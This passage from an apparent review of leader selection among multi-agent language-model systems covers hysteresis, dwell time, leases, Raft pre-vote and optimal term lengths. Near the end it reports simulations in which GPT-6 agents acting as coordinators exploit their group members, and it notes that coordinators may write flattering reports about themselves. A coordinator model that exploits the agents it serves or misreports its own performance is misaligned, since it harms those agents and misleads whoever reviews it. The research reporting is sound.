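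Liu and colleagues provide a more systematic comparison. They ran a benchmark of 30 computing tasks with groups of 2 to 100 agents and three openly available models, for 1,620 experiments in all. Each agent holds one part of the data, and a run succeeds only if every agent submits the correct answer. On level I tasks, such as finding the largest number, the group only has to combine simple partial results. Level II tasks, such as a running total, depend mainly on exchanges between neighbours. On level III tasks, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other.

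In this study, an agent counts as an emergent leader if it receives more than 1.5 times as many messages as the average agent in its group. For example, if the average is 20 messages, an emergent leader receives more than 30.

| Measure | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an emergent leader | 27.5% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Success with a leader | 56.8% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Success without a leader | 62.1% | 59.0% | 33.3% |

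Runs with a leader did worse than runs without one at every level. The gap was small on level I, where sending everything to one agent is a sensible plan. In one successful run, five agents sent their figures to Agent 0, which worked out the average and sent it back. The whole group had checked and submitted it within four rounds. On level III, no run with a leader succeeded. Liu and colleagues think the central agent was overwhelmed by the amount of data it had to process.

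That explanation is plausible for level III, but the figures don't prove that leaders cause failure. Agents may turn to one among them because a run is already going badly. Group size could also explain part of the gap, since the comparison separates the task levels but not the group sizes. In a pair, an agent needs more than three quarters of all messages to count as a leader, while in a group of 100 it needs only a little over 1.5 percent. Large groups also fail more often. The best model's success rate fell from 61 percent with two agents to 18 percent with 100.

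The measure also counts only messages received, which is narrower than coordination. An agent that receives many messages may only be collecting data, not directing others. The successor on the OpenAI board stood out for the assignments it sent, so the measure could have missed it. Some leaders in the benchmark also did not arise entirely spontaneously, because the instructions for some tasks suggested that the agents consider choosing a leader.

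Other experiments suggest that some structure helps, though not necessarily a leader. Dochkina saw hierarchies form spontaneously, but the fixed order with self-chosen roles scored 44 percent higher than full autonomy. It had also beaten central coordination. Less capable models did better with a rigid structure than with autonomy. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, some groups were told that one agent was the "CEO" and that the others should take assignments from it, but their games were about as bad as those of the other groups.

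A short discussion beforehand had a clearer effect. When Liu and colleagues gave groups running on their best model an extra round to discuss strategy before exchanging data, the success rate rose from 39.9 to 47.2 percent on level II and from 11.5 to 17.8 percent on level III. The agents could use that round to pick a leader or just to agree on who would send what to whom.

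## Rules that stop the role from changing hands too often

A group that keeps comparing its agents on noisy evidence will keep finding reasons to replace its coordinator, whether that coordinator was elected or emerged without a vote. Several rules, most of them from control engineering and distributed databases, limit this turnover, but any of them can also keep the wrong coordinator in place. Some depend on how well the candidates perform, and others depend only on elapsed time or on whether the incumbent still responds.

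### A margin for the challenger

Hysteresis is a rule that a challenger must beat the incumbent by a set margin before the role changes hands. Many thermostats work the same way. One might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't keep clicking on and off around 20. For a coordinator, the rule is to replace the incumbent only if

$$S_{\text{challenger}} - S_{\text{incumbent}} > h,$$

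where *S* is an agent's score and *h* is the margin.

Suppose two equally good agents are compared after every round, and the difference between their scores is drawn independently each time from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. With no margin, the challenger scores higher half the time, so the role changes hands in half of all rounds. If the challenger must lead by at least 2*s*, the role changes hands in only 2.3 percent of rounds, or about once in 44.

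The table gives the average number of rounds until the challenger takes over:

| Margin | Equal agents | Challenger better by *s* | Challenger better by 3*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| *s* | 6.3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 2*s* | 44 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| 3*s* | 741 | 44 | 2 |

The margin that prevents oscillation also delays replacing a weaker coordinator. A challenger better by *s* waits about six rounds at a margin of 2*s*, which is tolerable, but 44 rounds at 3*s*. A much better challenger takes over quickly at either margin.

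Suppose the scores measure pieces of work per round, *s* is one piece, and each change of coordinator loses the group five pieces, as in the coding task. Over 100 rounds, two equal agents without a margin would swap the role 50 times and lose 250 pieces. With a margin of 2*s*, they would lose about 11. Raising the margin to 3*s* would save nearly all of those 11 pieces, but the longer wait would lose the group another 38 each time a challenger really was better by one piece per round. The larger margin is therefore better only if such challengers are rare.

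A margin also helps a good coordinator stay once it has the role. If the better agent leads by *s*, the weaker one takes the role back after about six rounds when there is no margin and after about 741 rounds when the margin is 2*s*.

The rule depends on a decent estimate of the noise. If the true standard deviation is twice what the designer assumed, an intended margin of 2*s* is only one standard deviation, and equal agents change places every six rounds. A margin fixed in points can also become too large or too small when the tasks change. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, avoid this second problem by using a percentage. Their supervisor is software that chooses which of several automatic controllers should run a machine whose behaviour is partly unknown. Each controller has an error score, and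 lower is better. With a margin of 10 percent, the supervisor switches only when the active controller's error is at least 1.1 times the lowest, so multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change when it switches.

They also prove a limit on the number of switches. If there are *m* controllers and their errors only accumulate, the number of switches *N* satisfies

$$N \le 1 + m + \frac{m}{\ln(1+h)}\,\ln\frac{E_{\text{end}}}{E_{\text{start}}},$$

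where *E*<sub>start</sub> is the lowest error at the start and *E*<sub>end</sub> is the error of any one controller at the end. A controller takes over when its error is the lowest and loses the role when its error is 1 + *h* times the new lowest. Since no error ever falls, its own error must have grown by at least that factor in between. It can go through this only so many times before its error exceeds the total. For three controllers and a hundredfold growth in error, a 10 percent margin allows at most 148 switches, while a 100 percent margin allows at most 23.

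The limit does not apply to scores that are reset each round, as in the example with A and B. In that example, the role would keep changing about once every 44 rounds for as long as the group ran.

### Averaging the scores

Averaging several rounds reduces the noise. The average of four independent draws has half the standard deviation of one. If the group compares A and B only after every fourth round, using the average of those four rounds, a margin of 0.67*s* keeps changes between equal agents to about one in 44 rounds. A challenger better by *s* then waits 5.4 rounds on average, compared with 6.3 under the single-round rule with a margin of 2*s*.

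That is a small improvement, and it makes the group slower to react to a serious failure. A challenger better by 3*s* must now wait the full four rounds instead of 1.2. A running average also delays the reaction, because the incumbent's good rounds from before the failure stay in the average for a while.

Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, use a score in which each error counts for less as time passes, at a rate the designer chooses. A slower rate makes the score steadier, but a recent failure takes longer to show up.

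Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across many machines, uses both a margin and a time window when its autoscaler decides how many copies of a program to run. According to the reference page *kube controller manager*, the autoscaler by default ignores differences of less than 10 percent between the measured load and the target load. It also won't reduce the number of copies below the highest number it recommended in the past five minutes, but it can add copies without waiting. A group of agents could similarly require several bad rounds in a row before replacing a coordinator, but replace it at once after a single disastrous round.

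Averaging cannot remove an error that is in the same direction every round. If the incumbent writes the report that the others use to judge it, as the leaders did in the simulation by Faulkner and colleagues, and every report is flattering, the average will also be too favorable.

### A minimum time between changes

Dwell time is the minimum time between two changes of coordinator. Until it has passed, no challenger can take over, regardless of the scores. The ten-round commitment period in the coding task is an example.

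Dwell time slows oscillation but does not remove its cause, because the outcome again depends on noise once the dwell time ends. With a dwell time of ten rounds and no margin, two equal agents still change places about every 11 rounds. Reducing this to one change in 44 rounds without a margin would take a dwell time of 43 rounds, and a coordinator that failed in its second round would then keep the role for 41 more. A margin of 2*s* makes changes between equal agents just as rare, but a coordinator worse than its challenger by 3*s* would usually be replaced in a round or two.

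Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse raise the same objection to dwell time in control systems. They warn that the active controller's performance may become unacceptable before the rule permits a switch. In some nonlinear systems, the controlled quantities can even grow without limit in a finite time.

A looser version limits the average rate of change. In any stretch of time *T*, the number of changes *N* must satisfy

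$$N \le N_0 + \frac{T}{\tau},$$

where τ is the average dwell time and *N*<sub>0</sub> allows for a few changes close together. With τ = 10 rounds and *N*<sub>0</sub> = 2, a group can change coordinators at most five times in 30 rounds, but two of those changes can come in quick succession. If the first vote picks B and B immediately starts scheduling the work in the wrong order, the group can replace B at once.

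A group could use an allowance to limit how often the role changes hands. It would start with two changes, use one each time a new coordinator takes over, and regain one every ten rounds, up to a maximum of two. If noise caused two pointless changes, the group would have to keep even a terrible coordinator until it regained a change. Also requiring a challenger to beat the current coordinator by a margin would make this less likely.

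Hespanha and Morse did not need an allowance, because in their system the bound follows from the margin and the fading scores. They showed that switching by a percentage margin gives an average dwell time of

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(1+h)}{2\lambda m},$$

where λ is the rate at which old errors fade and *m* is the number of controllers. A bigger margin or a longer memory lengthens the guaranteed average, while more candidates shorten it. The reason for wanting slow switching was stability. Several controllers can each keep a system stable on their own and still make it unstable when the supervisor alternates between them too quickly. Hespanha and Morse proved that if all of them are stable by a common margin, some finite average dwell time is always long enough to prevent this.

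### Waiting after losing the role

A cool-down prevents an agent that has just lost the role from standing again for a set time. It would help with the machine in the bully algorithm that takes back the leadership after every restart. If the machine had to run for ten minutes before it could lead again, the others could keep the leader they had.

With only two agents, a cool-down is the same as a dwell time, because barring the previous coordinator leaves only the current one eligible. With three, a two-round cool-down may do very little, because the role could still pass from A to B to C and back to A, changing after every round. A longer cool-down would stop this cycle, but it would also exclude a good coordinator that had lost the role through one unlucky score. If its successor then failed, the group would have to choose from the remaining agents.

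Apache Kafka, a system that passes streams of data between programs, has a related rule. Candidates that lose an election must wait before trying again, and the wait grows with each failure. *KIP-996 Pre-Vote*, a design document for changes to Kafka's elections, drops this wait for candidates that run out of time, because the pre-vote described below already keeps them from disturbing the others. The wait remains for candidates that a majority has rejected.

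### Leases and heartbeats

A coordinator that holds the role on a lease loses the role unless it renews the lease in time, so each renewal acts as a heartbeat. As long as the coordinator keeps renewing, a challenger cannot take over, however good it is.

Kubernetes uses leases for its controller manager, the program that keeps a cluster of machines in the state its operators want. Several copies can run as a precaution, but only one leads at a time. Version 1.36 has these defaults:

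| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Retry period | 2 seconds | how long a copy waits between attempts to renew or obtain the lease |
| Renew deadline | 10 seconds | how long the leader keeps trying to renew before it stops leading |
| Lease duration | 15 seconds | how long the other copies wait after the last renewal they saw |

Suppose the leader loses its connection just after a renewal. It keeps trying to renew for ten seconds and then stops leading. The other copies can't take over until 15 seconds have passed, so nobody leads for about five seconds. This gap makes it unlikely that two copies will act as leader at once. The others also have to wait the full 15 seconds if the leader crashes.

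The gap is not a complete safeguard. Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024), the documentation for the underlying software library, warns that the method does not guarantee a single acting leader. Each copy measures time on its own clock, and the default settings tolerate one clock running up to about 1.5 times as fast as another. A leader might also freeze for 20 seconds, then finish what it was doing before noticing that a successor had taken over.

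Longer leases reduce needless changes, since a brief network problem is less likely to outlast them. The library's documentation advises operators to monitor how often the leader changes and lengthen the periods until changes are acceptably rare. But it also advises keeping the lease as short as the clocks allow, because a new set of copies may have to wait for an old lease to expire. *Make durations for CCCMO leader election operations compatible with the OpenShift standards* (Fedosin, 2021) proposed much longer settings for one component of OpenShift, a platform built on Kubernetes. The change set the lease to 137 seconds, the renew deadline to 107 and the retry period to 26, so that the leader could survive an interruption of the server that stores the lease. But a crash could then leave the component without a leader for more than two minutes.

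A missing heartbeat also doesn't reveal what went wrong. Google's *Managing Critical State*, a chapter on running reliable systems, describes pairs of file servers that exchange heartbeats. If one server cannot contact its partner, it sends a command to shut the partner down and takes over its files. But if only the connection is broken, both servers are still working, and each has the same reason to shut down the other.

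Leases are harder to time for language-model agents because one reasoning step or tool call can take minutes. A model that had to renew a 15-second lease itself would often lose the role in the middle of its work. A separate program could send the renewals, but they would show only that the program was running. Either way, B could renew its lease on time while scheduling the payment code before the database table.

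### Raft's pre-vote

In basic Raft, a machine that loses its connection can unseat a healthy leader. While disconnected, it receives no heartbeats, so it starts one election after another and raises its term number each time. It cannot win because it cannot reach any voters. When it reconnects, its term number is higher than the leader's, so the leader steps down and the cluster has to hold a new election.

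Pre-vote prevents this by making a machine check its support before calling an election. *Pre-voting in distributed consensus* (davecturner, 2017) credits the idea to Ongaro's thesis on Raft, where it is an optional step. In Kafka's version, a machine whose timer runs out asks the others whether they would vote for it, but leaves the term number unchanged. A machine refuses if it is following a leader and has successfully fetched data from it. The challenger raises the number and calls a real election only if a majority would support it. Machine 5 could therefore stay cut off for an hour and rejoin without disturbing the others.

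Without the refusals, a challenger may have enough support to win. In an example from Apache Kafka, two machines have up-to-date logs but an unreliable connection between them. One leads, the other loses contact with it, and the rest of the cluster would accept either. If the others agreed to every qualified challenger, the second machine would take over, the first would then lose contact with it, and the role could pass back and forth indefinitely. This stops when the others refuse because they are still in touch with the current leader. *4 modifications for Raft consensus* builds on pre-vote with a similar rule called "leader stickiness", which rejects some machines that nominate themselves.

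Partial connection failures of this kind can do a lot of damage. At the internet company Cloudflare, a faulty network switch left a small database unable to keep a stable leader. The database could not accept changes for about six minutes, but the resulting incident lasted more than six hours.

Pre-vote can also keep a leader in place when it can no longer do its job. Suppose machine 4 leads a cluster of five, machine 5 has crashed, and machine 4 then loses contact with everyone except machine 2. It cannot store changes on three machines, so no work gets done. Machines 1 and 3 try to elect a new leader, but machine 2 still receives messages from machine 4 and votes no. That leaves them with only two of the three votes they need, so they cannot replace machine 4. The design for Kafka therefore relies on a second rule, Check Quorum, under which a leader must step down if it cannot reach a majority.

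Language-model agents could copy the idea by having a dissatisfied agent ask the others whether they want an election before it calls one. A few short replies would use far fewer tokens than a full campaign. But the agents that the coordinator treats well would have little reason to agree, much like machine 2, so the group would need an equivalent of Check Quorum. For example, the coordinator might have to step down unless a majority of the agents regularly confirmed that they were still receiving usable assignments.

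### Control theory applied to AI agents

Three works from 2026 apply related ideas to AI agents that switch between ways of working or change their own design. None of them involves agents electing a leader.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, offer the most rigorous treatment. They consider a single AI agent that controls a physical system, such as a vehicle, and can switch between control strategies while it runs. Each strategy on its own must bring the system back towards its target at a rate of at least γ. A switch may increase the measured deviation from the target, but by no more than a factor ν. The agent may also adjust its own settings as it goes, which slows the recovery by an amount *L*ρ. Under these assumptions, Eslami and Yu prove that the system settles if the average dwell time satisfies

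$$\tau > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L\rho}.$$

The system needs enough time between switches to undo the harm of the last one. The faster the agent adjusts its settings, the longer it has to wait between switches. A similar result shows that delays from reasoning and tool calls also require a longer wait.

Eslami and Yu then prove that hysteresis can enforce such a wait. The agent switches to one strategy when a score rises to *h* and to the other when it falls to −*h*, so the score has to change by at least 2*h* between switches. If the score never changes faster than *M*, switches are at least 2*h*/*M* apart. With *h* = 1 and *M* = 0.1 per second, that is 20 seconds.

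The assumption about speed is hard to meet in an election. The scores of A and B in the earlier example can jump from one extreme to the other between rounds, and so could the scores that a language model gives other agents. When this happens, the proof doesn't guarantee a minimum time between changes of coordinator, although a margin still makes them rarer. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their conditions may be difficult to check for large language models. They leave groups of agents to future work and point out that several agents might each control a different part of the formula, so no single agent could verify it.

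The paper's tests are small simulations without a language model. In a system with two variables and two strategies, the formula predicted stability for dwell times above 1.30 seconds. The paper gives the boundary in the simulation as about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another, so the prediction was at least close. In another pair of runs, a system with a dwell time of 4 seconds settled and one with 0.4 seconds did not. But the second run also had longer delays and much faster adjustment, so the comparison cannot show how much of the failure was due to switching.

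Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, applies the formula from Hespanha and Morse to agents that run a company's computer systems. In one of his examples, an agent mistakes a surge of visitors for an attack and blocks them. A second agent sees the traffic fall and shuts down servers. When the first agent lets the visitors back in, too few servers are left to handle them. Under his rule, an agent may reverse its previous decision only if doing so improves its objective by a set margin.

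With eight possible modes, a 10 percent margin and slowly fading scores, Goujon calculates an average dwell time of about 12 seconds. He suggests a starting range of 30 seconds to 5 minutes for finance, but with the other values unchanged, 5 minutes would require a margin of about 1,000 percent. The formula therefore does little to help a designer choose a margin unless they also know how fast the scores should fade. Goujon calls applying the formula to agents a heuristic, since nothing shows that they meet its assumptions, and he reports no measurements. He also warns that reacting slowly can make an oscillation worse, because the correction arrives after the situation has changed.

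*Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long research tasks that can redesign parts of its own agent architecture when the same bottleneck keeps coming back, but only if the change passes a cost-benefit check. The paper compares four policies for making such changes, and the one with the check had the lowest median cost and the highest success rate, at 60.55 percent. The check resembles the inequality *g* × *r* > *c* for replacing B. A group of agents could apply the same check to its coordinator, but it would have to estimate the gain from the same noisy scores that cause the oscillation.

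## How long a binding term should last

A binding term is a commitment period of fixed length. A designer who can roughly estimate the losses from changing coordinators and from being stuck with a bad one can calculate the term length that minimizes the total.

### Balancing the two costs

Suppose a group reviews its coordinator every *L* rounds, and each review, including a handover, reduces the group's output by *c* pieces of work, or *c*/*L* per round. Suppose every coordinator starts out good but has a chance *r* per round of turning bad, perhaps because the task has changed. A bad coordinator lowers output by Δ pieces per round until the group replaces it at the next review.

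If *r* is small, the chance that the coordinator turns bad during a term is about *rL*. This can happen early or late, so on average half the term is left and the group loses Δ*L*/2. The expected loss per term is therefore *rL* × Δ*L*/2. Dividing by *L* and adding the cost of the review gives

$$\text{cost per round} \approx \frac{c}{L} + \frac{r\Delta L}{2}.$$

Longer terms reduce the first part and increase the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*L*² + *r*Δ/2, equals zero:

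$$L = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{r\Delta}}.$$

With the illustrative values *c* = 10, *r* = 0.01 and Δ = 4, the best term is √500, or about 22 rounds, and the group loses about 0.9 pieces per round. A term of 11 or 44 rounds would increase that loss by only about 25 percent, so a rough estimate of the best term is good enough. Because of the square root, even a fourfold error in *r* changes the recommended term by only a factor of two.

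Suppose each review catches a bad coordinator only half the time. A bad coordinator then stays one extra term on average, for 3*L*/2 rounds instead of *L*/2. The second part of the loss triples, and the best term becomes √(2*c*/(3*r*Δ)), or about 13 rounds. Even with that term, the group loses about 1.5 pieces per round. Making the reviews reliable would reduce this loss more than any further adjustment of the term.

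This assumes that each review is a fresh chance to notice the problem. If the coordinator writes flattering reports and the others believe them every time, shorter terms only add useless reviews.

Both results also hold only while bad spells take up a small share of the time. With perfect reviews every 22 rounds, the share is about 11 percent, and an exact calculation moves the best term only slightly, to 24 rounds. If coordinators instead turned bad after 2.5 rounds on average (*r* = 0.4), the formula would give a review every three or four rounds. But a new coordinator would save the group only 4 × 2.5 = 10 pieces before turning bad itself, which is no more than the group loses by holding a review, so the group might as well never hold one.

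The calculation also includes a handover at every review, even when the group keeps its coordinator. Suppose instead that a review uses five of the ten pieces, and a handover uses the other five only when the coordinator changes. The number of handovers then depends mostly on how often coordinators turn bad, so only the pieces used by the review matter for the length of the term. The best term falls to 16 rounds, and it would be seven if a review used just one piece.

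Some coordinators are bad from the start, as B was in the coding task. Over a 22-round term, a group loses 88 pieces under such a coordinator, twice as many as under one that turns bad halfway through. When the first vote is mostly a guess, it makes sense to hold the first review early and use longer terms after that.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied a similar trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. In their experiments, holes appeared and disappeared on a grid, and a simulated agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step.

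Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time on planning, but they did worse than cautious agents when it changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that were no longer there. The cost formula likewise gives shorter terms when the world changes faster (a higher *r*) and longer terms when planning takes more effort (a higher *c*).

More recently, *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that was told to write a new plan every 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps. The tests were a survival game similar to Minecraft and a search through a partly hidden network. In both, planning at an intermediate interval worked better than planning at every step or never planning. Frequent planning used more tokens, and the researchers argue that it also made the agent's behaviour unstable, for example by causing it to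 backtrack.

The shortest interval sometimes works better than an intermediate one. In *PilotRL* (2025), an agent in a small grid world did best when it made a new plan at every step. When it planned every five steps instead, its success rate fell by 14.96 percent. It also took 24.5 steps on average, compared with 18.2 when it planned every two steps. But its training also used a new plan at every step, which may have put it at a disadvantage with the longer intervals.

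The best interval can also depend on whether the group cares more about reducing model calls or avoiding failures. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal with agents that planned only from what they had seen. Both succeeded about equally often. In a navigation task where the guessing agents had accurate statistics about the hidden map, they needed about 40 percent fewer model calls, but more of their attempts failed. Without the statistics, they saved far fewer calls. A long commitment is therefore more attractive when the group has reliable information about what lies ahead and can tolerate a few failures.

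A group may not need to review its coordinator at fixed intervals. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned only when its partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In one setting, it made 2 new plans per episode and earned a reward of 1,533, while an agent that replanned every ten steps made 43 and earned 1,490. Similarly, a group could use long terms but hold an early review if the work went very differently from what the coordinator had predicted. The prediction would have to be specific, though, or a bad coordinator could explain away almost any result.

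As models become cheaper, reviews should cost less, which favours shorter terms, but handovers will still be disruptive. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) presents a model in which making a new plan eventually takes no resources. The best policy is then to replan at every disturbance, unless changing the plan creates work for the others involved, as a change of coordinator nearly always does.

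All this evidence concerns plans, not coordinators. An agent that changes its plan still remembers why it made the old one, but a new coordinator may not know its predecessor's reasons. The best term for a coordinator is therefore probably longer than the best interval between plans.

### Learning which coordinator is better

The cost formula assumes that a review shows whether the coordinator is bad. In practice, the group may know only how the work went under the incumbent, not how it would have gone under somebody else. This is a bandit problem, in which a player chooses one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds and sees only the result of that option. The player's regret is the extra loss compared with using the best single option throughout.

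In *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), Dekel, Ding and colleagues studied what happens when every switch adds a loss equal to the worst possible result in one round. They proved that in the worst case, regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. If the player could also see the results of the options it didn't choose, regret would grow only as √*T*, even with the same penalty for switching. Over a million rounds, that is a regret of 10,000 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

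*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gives the intuition. In the worst case, the player can find out which option is better only by switching between them. If it switches about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> times, the switching penalties add up to about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. If it switches far less often, it cannot identify the better option and loses about *T*<sup>−1/3</sup> per round, which also adds up to about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> over *T* rounds.

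The worst case arises when conditions drift. Suppose A coordinates the first 20 rounds and B the next 20, while the coding tasks gradually get easier. B's results will look better even if A is the better coordinator, so the group has to alternate between them to compare them fairly. If the results only varied at random from round to round, one long trial for each of the *K* candidates would be enough, which would require only *K* − 1 switches.

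A fixed term is one way to approach this problem. The player keeps each choice for a block of *B* rounds, so there are *T*/*B* blocks and the switches cost at most *T*/*B*. Without switching costs, the regret over *n* choices is about √(*Kn*). Here there are *T*/*B* choices, each lasting *B* rounds, which gives a total of about

$$\frac{T}{B} + \sqrt{KTB}.$$

The two parts are equal when *B* = (*T*/*K*)<sup>1/3</sup>. For three candidates and 1,000 rounds, that is about seven rounds, although the omitted constants could change the figure a lot. Unlike the 22-round term, this term grows with the length of the task.

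Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that keeping one option for a whole block is not the best strategy. Gan's method switches up to four times within a block, at random moments. It gives more weight to results close to a switch, because conditions just before and after a switch tend to be similar, which makes the comparison fairer. It also makes short detours to other options, and is more likely to after a bad result. This reduces regret by a factor of about log<sup>2/3</sup>(*T*/*K*), and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

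Copying this method directly for coordinators would be risky. A new coordinator knows least about the work in the rounds just after a handover, so giving those rounds more weight would make every newcomer look bad. In the bandit problem, the switching cost is counted separately and doesn't affect the results the player sees. The proofs also concern how regret grows over many rounds, so they offer little guidance for a task that lasts only 30 rounds.

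The gap between *T*<sup>2/3</sup> and √*T* suggests another approach. The agents that are not coordinating could each write a plan for the next round, which the group would score but not carry out. If the scores were reliable, the group could learn about the challengers without handing over the role.

### When a coordinator takes advantage of its term

In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), unlike in the discussion so far, the length of the term can affect how the coordinator behaves. Each agent in the model either works alone or joins a group and lets a self-interested coordinator, called a centre, make its decisions. Members share the cost of running the group, but the centre can exploit them, and they can leave only every *L* rounds.

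The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | number of agents in the group, including the centre | varies |
| *L* | rounds before members can leave | 5 |
| κ | cost of running a group for one round, shared equally | 1 |
| ℓ | what a member loses per round by giving up control | 0.6 |
| *d* | what the centre takes per round from each member it exploits | 0.4 |
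| δ | chance that the game continues after each round | 0.99 |
| α | chance that an exploited member notices and leaves at the next opportunity | 1 |
| *D*(*m*) | increase in the centre's own cost per round if one member leaves | 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) |

An agent working alone loses κ per round. A member that the centre does not exploit loses κ/*m* + ℓ. Joining is worthwhile if *m* is at least κ/(κ − ℓ), which is 2.5 here, so the group needs at least three agents.

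Now suppose the centre starts exploiting one member at the beginning of a term. It takes *d* in every round of the term, but each later round is a little less likely to happen. The expected gain is

$$d + \delta d + \dots + \delta^{L-1}d = d\,\frac{1-\delta^L}{1-\delta}.$$

If the member leaves at the end of the term and nobody replaces it, the centre pays an extra *D*(*m*) in every round from then on. The expected loss is

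$$\alpha\,\frac{\delta^L D(m)}{1-\delta}.$$

The threat of leaving deters exploitation only if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives the condition

$$\alpha\delta^L D(m) \ge d(1-\delta^L).$$

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group accountable if it meets this condition. When the cost of running a group does not depend on its size, *D*(*m*) is κ/(*m* − 1) − κ/*m*, or κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)). The condition then becomes

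$$m(m-1) \le \frac{\alpha\kappa\delta^L}{d(1-\delta^L)}.$$

At *L* = 5, the right side is 48.5, so the largest accountable group has seven agents (7 × 6 = 42, while 8 × 7 = 56). The centre gains 1.96 by exploiting one member for the whole term. It would lose 2.26 if that member left a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight, because the centre needs each member less as the group grows.

Changing only *L* gives these results:

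| Term *L* | Right side of the condition | Largest accountable group | Fewest centres for 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 48.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 23.6 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 3 | 10 |
| 40 | 5.1 | 2 | none possible |

The last column assumes that every agent belongs to a group that is both attractive and accountable. At *L* = 40, no group size works, because only a pair is accountable and a group needs at least three agents to be attractive. This is already true at *L* = 35.

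A longer term weakens the deterrent because the centre can take *d* for more rounds, and its loss begins later, or never comes if the game ends first. With 20-round terms, the centre gains 7.28 by exploiting one member, while losing that member from a group of seven would reduce its payoff by only 1.95.

Solving the condition for *L* gives the longest term that keeps a group of a given size accountable:

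$$L \le \frac{\ln\!\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha\kappa}{d\,m(m-1)}\right)}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With the same values, the limit is 34 rounds for a group of three, 11 for five and 2 for ten. The model leaves out the cost of reviews and handovers, so shorter terms always score better and it can give only an upper limit. A designer could calculate both this limit and the term that minimises the group's costs, then use the shorter.

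The limits also depend on the other values. If an exploited member had only a 50 percent chance of noticing and leaving, the largest accountable group at *L* = 5 would have five agents instead of seven. If the chance of another round fell from 0.99 to 0.9, it would have two, because the centre would have less to lose from future rounds.

The exact figures don't apply to a team that elects one coordinator for everyone. Its members usually can't leave individually, but they may be able to vote the coordinator out. Losing the role would probably hurt a coordinator more than losing one member out of seven, so longer terms might still be safe. However, if a coordinator can lose the role only at the end of its term, a longer term still gives it more time to benefit from bad behaviour first.

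### Thirty agents and their centres

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the model in five pairs of simulations, with 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models they used. In one simulation of each pair, all the agents started in a single group under a randomly chosen centre. In the other, they all started alone and could volunteer to become a centre. Each simulation had 20 epochs, or terms, of five rounds.

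After each term, members automatically left any centre that had exploited them. The remaining centres chose whether to continue, and their other members chose whether to stay. Agents without a group could volunteer, and the software picked one volunteer at random to become a new centre. The rest then chose a centre or worked alone. An agent that had left a centre could not return immediately but might be able to later.

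The agents formed several groups, but these kept changing. In 117 of the 200 terms, there were at least two groups of three to seven agents, the range the model predicts to be both attractive and accountable. Some groups grew to 14, well above the limit of seven. Agents joined large groups to share the cost, centres exploited them, and the groups broke up again.

Exploitation was common in both versions:

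| Result | Started in one group | Started alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the surplus | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary members' share of the surplus | −4.4% | 8.1% |

The surplus is what the agents gained in total compared with working alone. The centres' share can exceed 100 percent because an exploited member gives up 1/*m* + 0.6 + 0.4, always more than the 1 it would give up alone. Ordinary members lost overall in four of the five runs where everyone started in one group, but gained slightly in all five where everyone started alone. With only five pairs, the difference between the two versions is suggestive at best.

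The threat of leaving deterred centres less than the model predicts, even though exploited members always left. The likely reason is that the model assumes nobody replaces them, whereas in the simulations former members could return and others could join. Suppose a replacement arrives one term after the departure. The centre then bears the extra cost for only *L* rounds, which multiplies its expected loss by 1 − δ<sup>*L*</sup>. That factor cancels against the same factor in the gain, leaving

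$$\alpha\delta^L D(m) \ge d.$$

At *L* = 5, *D*(*m*) would have to be at least 0.42. It is 0.5 in a pair but only 0.17 in a group of three, so no attractive group would be accountable. Shortening the term to a single round wouldn't help if the replacement still came one term later, because the centre's gains and losses would both shrink.

A newcomer makes up for a departure only if it wouldn't have joined otherwise. If it was coming anyway, the group is still one member smaller than it could have been. A centre that treats every newcomer as a replacement will therefore underestimate what it loses by exploiting members.

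A comparison with the larger model, GPT-6 Sol, suggests that expectations about replacements matter. The researchers gave Sol the same situations that Luna had faced, without acting on its answers. Both models nearly always volunteered to become a centre when they could, Luna in 96.53 percent of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.17 percent. But in 1,988 decisions about exploitation, Sol chose to exploit at least one more member 41.80 percent of the time, compared with 31.79 percent for Luna. Even in groups of three to seven, where the theoretical model predicts no exploitation, Sol did so 31.46 percent of the time and Luna 20.76 percent.

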